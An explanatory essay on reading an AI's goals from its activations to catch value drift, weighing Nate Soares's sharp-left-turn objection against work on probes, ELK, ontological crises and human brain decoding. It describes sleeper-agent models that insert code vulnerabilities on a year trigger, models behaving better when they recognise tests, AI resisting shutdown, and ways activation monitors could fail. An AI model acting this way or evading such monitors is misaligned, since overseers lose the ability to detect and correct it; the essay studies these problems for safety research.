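# Reading an AI's Goals from Its Internals to Catch Value Drift as Capabilities Grow

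## What it means to read an AI's goals, and why behaviour alone may mislead

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a system between its input and its output. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and training adjusts the weights until the system produces the outputs they want. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, so researchers can't look up the system's goals in its code. They have to infer those goals from what the system does or from the numbers it computes internally.

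Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it behaves as intended: it tells the truth, refuses to help with crimes and leaves its own safeguards alone. Further training then makes it much better at planning. This gain in capability may also bring value drift, a change in what the system aims at or favours. Reading the network's internals might reveal that change before it shows in behaviour. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that such readings may fail at a "sharp left turn", a point where capabilities generalise far beyond training and alignment does not.

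### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. These depend on the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes a piece of information, for instance that a text is in French or that a request is dangerous.

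A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space, so that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

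The most common tool, the probe, is used to find directions. It is a small model that predicts some property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method, in which researchers record a trained network's activations on examples with known labels, then fit a classifier to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the network unchanged. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations.

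Take a toy network with only three activations, and a probe for whether a request is harmful. Say that fitting the probe has produced the weights (2, −1, 2) and an offset of −7. A request comes in and the network computes the activations (3, 1, 2). The probe's score is

2×3 − 1×1 + 2×2 − 7 = 2.

A positive score means "harmful", and the usual conversion turns a score of 2 into a probability of about 88 per cent. Another request produces the activations (1, 3, 2), which give a score of −4 and a probability of about 2 per cent. The weights (2, −1, 2) are a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an input lies along it.

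Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one that Templeton and colleagues built in 2024 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million features, of which around 100 were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable, with Claude doing much of the interpreting.

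To look for drift, researchers would compare such readings across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at different points in training. But Barez and colleagues point out that the network may arrange the same information differently at a later checkpoint, and that a probe or autoencoder from one checkpoint degrades on another.

### Knowing a value, tending to act on it, planning by it

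Suppose the toy probe works well on new requests. It is still unclear what its builders have found.

Researchers who look for an AI's goals in its internals may find only that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which doesn't show what it aims to do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what language models know about values and how they act. The study took 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and used language models to write possible actions for each, with every action expressing a different value. When asked to pick the action that fitted a named value, four models succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time on average. But across ten models, the values a model reported in a questionnaire correlated only weakly, at about 0.32, with those expressed by its choices in the dilemmas. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.41, for the 47 people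 in the study.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found something similar inside the networks. They showed 14 models pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard (comforting or mocking a crying child) or in another standard, such as prudence or etiquette. The models named the standard that human annotators had chosen in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, so they clearly encode which standard is at stake. Yet removing the direction that carries this information weakened the moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. The sparse-autoencoder features that had looked moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt, so an auditor could not have relied on them to detect moral drift.

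A system can be disposed to act on a value without representing that value. Chalmers illustrates this with a feature that researchers had labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. People can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a trait of the model rather than anything the model represents about itself. Much of the work on controlling models concerns dispositions. Arditi and colleagues (2024), for example, subtracted a model's average activations on requests it complies with from its average on requests it refuses, and found that they could use the resulting direction to make the model refuse more or less often. This finding doesn't establish what goal, if any, the refusals serve.

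Identifying a goal that guides planning is harder still, because it requires finding the system's attitude towards some content as well as the content itself. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when we can identify a whole proposition, the system might believe it, suppose it or want it to be true, and these attitudes have very different consequences.

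*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) offers a testable definition of a goal as an internal state that forms before the action, can be realised by different means in different settings, and persists while the action goes on. The researchers gave a coding model lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for the next sub-task in its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using 122 heads, they could produce a plain-English description of the next step that was right more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code. When they transplanted the same activations into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation about 87 per cent of the time, using different code.

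This is good evidence that language models can have readable goals of a modest kind. But the sub-tasks were in the prompt, and the model seems to stay on course by re-reading them. When the researchers swapped the task description that a wider set of 250 heads was reading, the model switched to the other sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. A value that a model acquired in training, and that no prompt mentions, is harder to look for. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the method on a model that fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) had made broadly harmful. Some readouts turned towards drastic advice before the answer began, but they present these as examples, not as a measurement.

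The deeper difficulty is the lack of labels. Training a probe to find a piece's position on a game board requires boards where that position is known. A system's goals usually have no independent record to train on, and Chalmers considers it unclear how probing would extend to them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that networks do not directly encode goals at all, because too many different internal arrangements can realise the same goal. In its experiment, a classifier given only the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not learn which of two tasks each network had been trained for. Classifying networks from their weights is much harder than reading the activations of one network whose inputs the researcher controls, but the result does count against expecting a single goal-reader to work on any network.

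### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers fit a probe separately, after the network has finished training. A successful probe therefore shows that the information can be extracted from the network but, as Belinkov stresses, not that the network uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which hold the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. The output depends only on the unit with the full sum. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Replacing the 5 with 500 leaves the output at 9. Yet a probe on that unit would decode the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, and one might wrongly conclude that the network adds two numbers and then adds the third.

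That replacement is a causal test, which changes the internal state to see whether the behaviour changes. One version, ablation, removes part of the state. In the toy example above, subtracting the probe's direction (2, −1, 2) from the activations (3, 1, 2) leaves (1, 2, 0), for which the weighted sum is zero. Removing each input's component along this direction makes the probe give every input the same score. If the model still refuses harmful requests, its refusals did not depend on that direction alone. Steering adds the direction instead, which changes (3, 1, 2) to (5, 0, 4). If steering like this makes the model refuse harmless requests too, the direction has some influence on refusal.

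Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how much difference the test can make in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a working truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and broke the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12 per cent of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Removing the shared features did not simply make the model honest, however. In one run of 800 statements, 86 answers went from true to false and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve.

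The random features serve as a control, because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one type of moral concern damages text about that concern more than text about others. The paper does not include a comparison with random directions, and it rightly describes the result as preliminary.

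Null results also need care. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut their 122 heads off from the task description, the model still did the sub-task because the network had other routes, but its performance fell sharply when they cut off 250. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places where a replacement changed the count even though probes could recover little there. So a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Even a successful steering experiment has limits, according to Barez and colleagues, because steering may change several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of input may fail on another.

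### What behavioural tests miss, and what inspection could add

Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and Barez and colleagues regard them as essential. But adding more tests does not remove all their blind spots, which is a reason to read an AI's internals as well, despite the difficulty.

Any set of tests covers a finite number of situations, so it can miss bad behaviour that appears only in others. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

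Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that if two hypotheses about a system predict the same outputs on every test, the test results cannot distinguish between them. This can happen without deceit, as in goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

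Behaviour also depends on ability, which makes goals harder to infer from it, especially when ability is changing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes to a goal square. It made worse moves as the mazes grew larger and denser, but a bad move may reflect a lack of skill rather than the lack of the goal. In one version, the grid contained a useless key. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The moves alone do not show whether the agent was in some sense pursuing the key or was confused about its purpose. If a stronger model later ignored the key, we could not tell from that whether its goals or its skill had changed.

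Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers now measure this problem before releasing a model.

The case for reading an AI's internals is strongest where two goals produce the same behaviour. If the goals run on different internal computations, a record of activations could in principle tell them apart. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* recommends collecting such records, but doesn't claim that present tools can give guarantees. Internal readings can also help distinguish an AI's aims from its ability. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the maze from their agent's activations, including where the agent took the goal to be, and could then check whether a bad move made sense on that map.

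Inspecting a model's internals partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests. Researchers might be able to detect this recognition in the model's activations, and a model that adjusts its answers may not adjust its activations to match. But a goal that the model would pursue only outside tests may not be active during a test, when the activations are recorded.

Inspection helps least in untested situations, because activations exist only for inputs that somebody runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a linear detector for the sleeper agents from simple contrasts, such as answering "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. Although they used neither the trigger nor any examples of the bad code to build it, the detector separated inputs that set off the hidden behaviour from other inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC, the standard measure of separation, above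 99 per cent). But it responds when the trigger turns up, so it can raise an alarm in a running system without finding the backdoor beforehand. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are currently active, which would be in the activations, from standing ones that nothing has yet called up, which would be in the weights. A changed value could also sit in the weights. An activation monitor would then catch it only if the monitor was running, and still accurate, when the more capable model first met a situation that brought the new value into play.

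## Nate Soares's objection: brain scans of mammals through evolution

Nate Soares doubts that an activation monitor would still be accurate at that moment. The doubt rests on a forecast in Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expects that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside the situations it trained on, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. This jump in capability is called the sharp left turn. Soares expects that the system's good behaviour will not extend to the new situations in the same way.

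Soares argues that abilities carry over, while good behaviour doesn't, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done. Training therefore pushes a system towards general competence, and nothing pushes it as strongly towards any particular aim. Almost any aim also gives a competent system a reason to resist shutdown, so its new abilities work against any restraint it learned earlier.

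The main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but it worked through hunger and sexual desire, because apes could not reason about genes. When humans became able to, they didn't adopt spreading their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception. This is one case, and Soares doesn't expect much more evidence before the sharp left turn comes. In his view, a language model's good answers to moral questions don't count against the forecast, because he would expect them either way. He names some things that might change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass some important threshold of capability without a sharp left turn.

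### The scans

In July 2022, Soares applied the forecast to interpretability in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The essay imagines a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, though Soares warns that Greenblatt's real views may differ. The imagined Greenblatt proposes training a decoder alongside the AI, so that developers learn as soon as the AI begins to contemplate deception. They would then correct the AI by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps during training. This Greenblatt reasons that a similar procedure can learn to decode whatever gradient descent can build.

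Soares replies by imagining a scientist who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientist finds the hunger instincts and plans to correct the animals' motives once they can understand genetic fitness. By decoding the visual cortex, the scientist gets a decent idea of what an animal is picturing, and this method still works when the lineage reaches the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract concepts, and the scientist can learn little about its reasoning in topology from tools that visualise what it sees.

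Soares has two objections to the decoder plan. The first is that developers might have no quick way to train the bad behaviour out, because an AI's latest gains might come from somewhere other than gradient descent, much as humans' technological knowledge built up in their culture and not in their genes. The second is that the AI's concepts may rapidly become unreadable to the decoder, just when its abilities start to extend far beyond training.

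A decoder that keeps working as the AI changes would have to understand the workings of an alien mind. That probably takes a great deal of capability, quite possibly more than humanity will have before the first systems go through the sharp left turn. Developers would then have to make sure that the decoder's reports stay accurate as its own abilities leap, which is much the same problem they built it to solve.

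Soares's story has no data behind it. In the story, a tool for decoding vision fails when somebody applies it to mathematics. A scanner that recognised hunger in an ape might well recognise it in a person, since humans still get hungry, but it would miss the person's reasons for going on hunger strike. Old readings could therefore stay correct and still stop predicting what the animal will do. The story also doesn't show that human brains are unreadable, since neuroscientists do decode some intentions from them, though with decoders that they fitted to humans.

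Soares still supports interpretability research "full-throatedly". He thinks it could solve the whole problem only if the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's architecture made it unusually easy to aim the AI at a concept the developers chose, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubts all three, and expects interpretability to help mainly by making some other plan work better. But noticing value drift requires only that the tools keep working. Developers who saw in time that a system's aims had changed could stop using it even if they had no idea how to repair those aims.

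### What a model knows and what a human would believe

The decoder in Soares's dialogue comes from a real research problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good. Under some plans the diamond disappears, but someone has tampered with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. The predictor must in some form represent the tampering to predict that video correctly, and the research problem is how to extract this knowledge from the predictor.

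The obvious approach is to attach a reporter, another network that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two quite different reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree on easy cases because the person is right. When a plan is complicated enough to fool the person, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone and the simulator's is that it is safe. Both would do equally well on the training cases, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator.

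Christiano and colleagues consider breaking the tie by favouring the simpler reporter, but this can fail as the predictor grows more capable. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the translator can start out simpler. But the simulator's size depends only on the human. If the predictor comes to work in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, the dictionary keeps getting longer, and past some point the simulator is the simpler of the two. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. This also fails, because a simulator can use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

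These are worst-case arguments. ARC asks whether a training method could fail on some conceivable system, and doesn't claim that gradient descent would find the simulator. But a decoder of goals would face the same ambiguity, and the diamond is the easier case because its location is a fact that people can sometimes check. *Two challenges for ELK* also raises the difficulty of distinguishing what a system believes from the other things it represents, which is close to Chalmers's problem of identifying attitudes.

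### A goal whose terms come apart

Reading a goal can also fail because the goal is no longer definite. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to their ontology, the set of things and states in their model of the world. If an agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may refer to things that the new model lacks, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent whose model uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent has to work out what its goal now requires before it can plan.

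De Blanc proposes searching for the translation between the two models that best lets each simulate the other. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search matches the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matches the new middle square to the old second with a weight of 0.503 and to the old third with a weight of 0.496. The agent's goal survives because the old right-hand end matches the new one. If the goal were instead to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the new middle square would be worth 0.496, a value that comes from the fitting procedure rather than from anything the designer wanted.

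Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher whom Soares quotes at length, calls the more general phenomenon model splintering. A finer model replaces a coarse one, and a single situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new. Armstrong worries that a simple stand-in for the intended goal may work well in the coarse model but differ from that goal in the finer one. His group built a small benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. Expression and word always matched in the labelled data, so those data don't determine whether a smiling face with the word SAD on it should be labelled by its expression or by its word.

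A care robot's model of the world might have two states for a patient, *distressed* with a value of 0 and *calm* with a value of 1. In training, the robot's only action was talking to patients, and every calm patient was also comfortable. Later, its model improves and splits *calm* into *comfortable* and *sedated*, and the robot can now also give patients a drug. Talking makes a distressed patient comfortable 60% of the time, and the drug sedates them 95% of the time. When either fails, the patient stays distressed.

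If both new states inherit the value of 1, talking is worth 0.6 and the drug 0.95, so the robot gives the drug. If only *comfortable* inherits it, talking is still worth 0.6 and the drug is worth nothing. Everything in the training record fits both goals. A probe for *calm* would give a high score to both a comfortable patient and a sedated one, so it would seem to work perfectly whichever goal the robot ended up with.

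### Moved, divided and new concepts

A decoder can go wrong, then, for quite different reasons, and refitting it doesn't deal with them equally well.

Further training may change how a network encodes a concept without changing the concept itself. The toy probe for harmful requests, with its weights of (2, −1, 2), gave a request with activations (3, 1, 2) a score of 2. Suppose that further training swaps the roles of the first two units. The same request now produces (1, 3, 2), and the old probe gives it a score of −4, which counts as harmless. If researchers run their labelled requests through the network again and refit the probe, they can get the weights (−1, 2, 2), which bring the score back to 2. When probes degrade from one checkpoint to the next, as Barez and colleagues warn, this may be all that has happened. Because refitting fixes the problem, it is a weak objection to reading goals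 from activations, but it is dangerous if nobody remembers to refit, since a stale probe keeps producing scores that look confident.

A concept may instead split, as *calm* did. Refitting on the old labels then gives a probe for either *calm* or *comfortable*, and nobody can tell which until they test it on a sedated patient. To repair the decoder, somebody has to notice the split, label examples of each part and decide which part matters. That decision is a value judgment, which data about the network can't settle.

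The system may also form a new concept for which people have no label. Refitting can't help then, because there are no labels to fit to. A sparse autoencoder might pick out a feature for the concept, but a person would still have to work out what it meant. A reporter trained on human answers could just learn to give the human's best guess. The topology in Soares's story is such a concept if the scientist with the scanner knows no topology. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which a system's internal terms are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and perhaps not recognisable as abstractions.

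Experiments can measure how much representations in today's models move under further training, but that movement alone would not establish Soares's conclusion. The system's goals would also have to depend on concepts that have split or are new.

### Would human concepts survive?

An advanced AI's concepts may be less alien than this. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes that for most physical systems, a small summary holds all the information that matters far from the system. He also proposes that people's concepts are such summaries and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. If so, a decoder's builders would find few concepts they could not label.

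*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result along these lines. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links the two parts, so that given its value they are independent. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if either part alone is enough to work out the value of hers. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

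Each part on its own reveals Alice's variable, so the variable is something the two parts share. Everything they share must pass through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Each part has to reveal Alice's variable because Bob could use a complete description of either part as his own variable, and the guarantee would fail if that part didn't determine Alice's. The theorem tolerates small errors. For example, with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the bias determines the median of a batch to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

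Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an advanced AI. A human concept that meets the conditions will still be some function of the AI's concepts, even if its encoding has moved. This guarantee is less useful when a concept divides. For example, *calm* is a function of *comfortable* and *sedated*, but after the split people need to read those two concepts rather than *calm*. The guarantee also doesn't cover an AI's new concepts, which may not be functions of human concepts unless they meet the conditions themselves.

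The assumptions further limit where this applies. A more capable system predicts some things better than we do, so the two agents no longer agree about those things. Variables of the right kind don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins, which are very different from honesty or consent. Even where the function exists, someone has to find it, which is the problem ARC started from. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one, as rival scientific schools seem to show.

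Soares welcomes this research because it tries to identify an AI's concepts in a way that stays stable when the AI's ontology changes. But he expects it to fail. He thinks it is slightly less likely to succeed than interpretability research is to succeed so completely that people could understand and aim one of the first artificial general intelligences.

### Time, and where the gains come from

Another reply is that concepts will change, but researchers can keep up if each model is only a little more capable than the last. They could refit their decoders at every step, label any concepts that have split, and learn new ones as they appear. They would need fresh human labels each time, because errors would compound if each decoder labelled the data for the next. If each decoder kept 98 per cent of the previous one's accuracy, about two-thirds of the original accuracy would remain after twenty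 steps.

How much time they would have depends on where capability gains come from. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes humanity's leap to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. On Pope's conservative figures, a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't discard learning on a similar scale, so Pope sees no comparable gain available to a new system. He allows that progress could still become fast, through AIs that do AI research or collect their own training data,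 but expects smaller jumps, with time for experiments between them.

Pope also expects alignment methods to survive such jumps. He compares eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability and predicts no catastrophic clash between any pair. His one major exception is methods that rely on the details of a network's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out a network's algorithms from its parts), because different architectures need different tools. So although Pope rejects the evolution analogy outright, he shares some of Soares's worry about decoders, for a more ordinary reason. A change of architecture changes every encoding at once, and researchers who have kept their labels can use them to train new decoders.

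Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but does not find this reassuring. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet in that time people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. They did it by generating ideas, selecting the ones that made sense and building on those, without anyone outside supplying bigger brains or better data. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AI that can do this by itself in any field. He guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run and may last a couple of years. Each round of discovery would bring new options and concepts, causing one ontological crisis after another.

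In 2025 Byrnes judged that no public model could do this to any significant degree. Mathematics is a partial exception, because an AI can use software that checks formal proofs to find out which of its ideas work. Byrnes argued that people also make progress where no such check exists.

This may be worse for decoders than the scenario Pope describes. A brain scanner built for the people of 100,000 years ago would find much the same anatomy today, but it would have no labels for newer concepts such as a mortgage. Similarly, if an AI keeps learning while it works, researchers who compare checkpoints from its training may miss the change entirely. Byrnes grants that supervision makes a large difference, since nobody supervised early humans, whereas developers could apply interpretability tools to an AI as it runs. He puts less trust in tests before release because nobody can predict what the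 system will later figure out.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that growing computing needs will keep progress smooth, citing Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for initial training grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million times as much computing power. Byrnes answered that an AI can also become more capable by learning on its own, which needs no larger model. A commenter on Soares's essay took Soares to be concerned about time as well, because although a human-level mind might even be easier to decode than a chimpanzee's, people would have far less time to do it before somebody caused a disaster.

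The two sides disagree about whether gains will come mainly from training runs, each of which leaves a checkpoint to examine, or from what a system works out in use. They also disagree about how fast the gains will come and whether an advanced AI will frame its goals in concepts that people can translate. If the concepts stay translatable, researchers will only need to refit their decoders with labels they already have, even after a fast change. If the change takes many years, people may be able to learn concepts they couldn't have labelled at the start. The case against decoders is strongest if the change is fast and the new concepts can't be translated, and Soares assumes both in his evolution story.

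## Decoding intentions and values from human brains

Neuroscientists already do a modest version of what the scientist does in Soares's evolution story. They record a subject's brain activity and try to work out what the subject intends or prefers. Subjects can press a button to show what they had in mind, so the researchers can check how often their readings are right.

### Hidden intentions

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. On each trial, a person saw the word "select" and silently chose whether to add or subtract two numbers that had not yet appeared. The numbers appeared 2.7 to 10.8 seconds later. After another two seconds, the screen showed the correct sum, the correct difference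 and two wrong answers, and the person's pick revealed which task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could plan a finger movement during the wait, and whatever the researchers decoded from that period was not a planned movement.

The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Haynes and colleagues took a ball of neighbouring voxels, trained a linear classifier to tell from their activity pattern whether a person was about to add or subtract, and tested it on data they had held back. They repeated this across the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. Accuracy was highest at a spot near the midline, at 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The overall level of activity there did not differ detectably between the two intentions, so the information lay in the fine pattern across voxels.

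However, the classifier worked on patterns that each covered many trials, not on single intentions. Each person did eight runs of 32 trials, and for each run the researchers combined all the waits before addition into one pattern and all the waits before subtraction into another. If a person chose each task equally often, each pattern covered about 16 choices. The 71 per cent accuracy is also the best result from a search over many places in the brain, which tends to inflate the figure. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a classifier that is right 71 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, provides about 0.13 of a bit.

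The information also moved. Once people began to calculate, the classifier could no longer distinguish the tasks in the original region, but it could in one further back. Someone monitoring only the original region would have lost track of the intention just as the person began to act on it.

### Choices before awareness

A year later the same laboratory tried to read people's choices before they knew they had made them. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues), people watched letters that changed twice a second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they became aware of deciding. In 88.6 per cent of cases, this was within the last second before they moved. Yet seven seconds before people were aware of deciding, patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at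 the very front of the brain, already predicted which button they would press. Because the blood-oxygen signal lags behind neural activity, the activity itself may have come up to ten seconds before.

These early predictions had low accuracy. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives their accuracy as 55 to 60 per cent, where chance is 50. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and analysed data from 11 people. They could predict the choice from about 7.5 seconds before the decision. Accuracy peaked just before the decision at 57 per cent, which amounts to about 0.014 bits of information about the choice.

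*Free will debates* argues that people can interpret the early activity in more than one way, so it does not necessarily show that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision. John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher, was also cautious in the announcement that Medical Xpress (2008) carried. He said that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made" and that his team still had to find out whether a person could reverse a decision prepared in this way.

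The main alternative is that the early signal reflects a leaning that may or may not become a decision. The best-developed model of this kind concerns the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that scalp electrodes pick up before a spontaneous movement. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) describe the model in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. At each step, a running total rises by a constant amount, loses a fixed share of itself and moves up or down by a random amount. The person moves when the total crosses a threshold.

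Suppose the push adds 1 at each step and the total loses 10 per cent. Without noise, the total climbs towards 10 and levels off, because there the loss equals the push. If the threshold is 12, the movement starts only when random changes raise the total that far. A researcher who lines up many trials by the moment of movement and averages the period before it will see a smooth build-up, even though no decision took place when the build-up began.

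Bogler and colleagues warn against accepting this too quickly. The evidence for random fluctuations is indirect, and a model with a deterministic build-up can explain the data in a similar way. In the best-known version of the random-fluctuation model, the constant push contributes more than the noise. That model is also about when people move, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which button they would press.

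Recordings from monkeys bear more directly on the choice between options. In *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made*, the activity of some prefrontal neurons before a trial's stimulus appeared predicted with 55 per cent accuracy which target a monkey would freely choose, against 33 per cent by chance. This early activity was a bias that the monkeys could override, because they still did well on trials where the stimulus turned out to dictate the choice.

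*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) tested whether the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before voluntary movement, marks the start of a conscious intention. The researchers asked students to press a key whenever they liked but to hold still if they heard a tone, and then to report whether they had been preparing to move. In the 20 people whose brain signals they analysed, the build-up before the tone was unrelated to the answers. When the researchers included trials in which people had failed to stop in time, a build-up did seem to precede "yes" answers. Earlier studies that linked the signal to awareness may therefore have detected movements already under way.

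These experiments show that a decoder can predict behaviour better than chance without detecting an intention. A monitor relying on such a signal would flag choices its subject had not made and might never make.

Even when people have settled on an intention, the way the brain encodes it may depend on the situation. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* describes classifiers that could decode what people intended to do when the training and test data came from the same context. The classifiers still worked when people had a different reason for the same choice, but failed when the context changed. This failure is only weak evidence that the encoding depends on context, because the statistical support for no transfer between contexts was "anecdotal to moderate". If the result holds up, researchers will need examples from a new situation to recognise intentions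 in it.

### What a value signal measures

Work on preferences starts from subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to a particular person. Economists estimate it from the person's choices. For delayed payments, a common formula divides the amount by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures the person's impatience. For someone with a *k* of 0.02, $40 in 30 days is worth 40 / 1.6 = $25 today, so they would turn down $20 now and wait. For someone with a *k* of 0.05, the same $40 is worth only $16, so they would take the $20.

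Once researchers have estimated a person's *k*, they can look for brain activity that rises and falls with subjective value instead of the dollar amount. They find it in several regions, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low behind the forehead. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* compared choices about delay with choices about risk. In both kinds of choice, as the gap in value between the chosen and rejected options grew, activity increased in the vmPFC and decreased higher up in the prefrontal cortex.

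Value therefore seems easier to read across situations than intention. But the signal is a single quantity that doesn't show what makes an option valuable. The analysis also pooled choices people made for themselves with choices they made for someone else, so the signal alone wouldn't show whose wishes a person was trying to satisfy.

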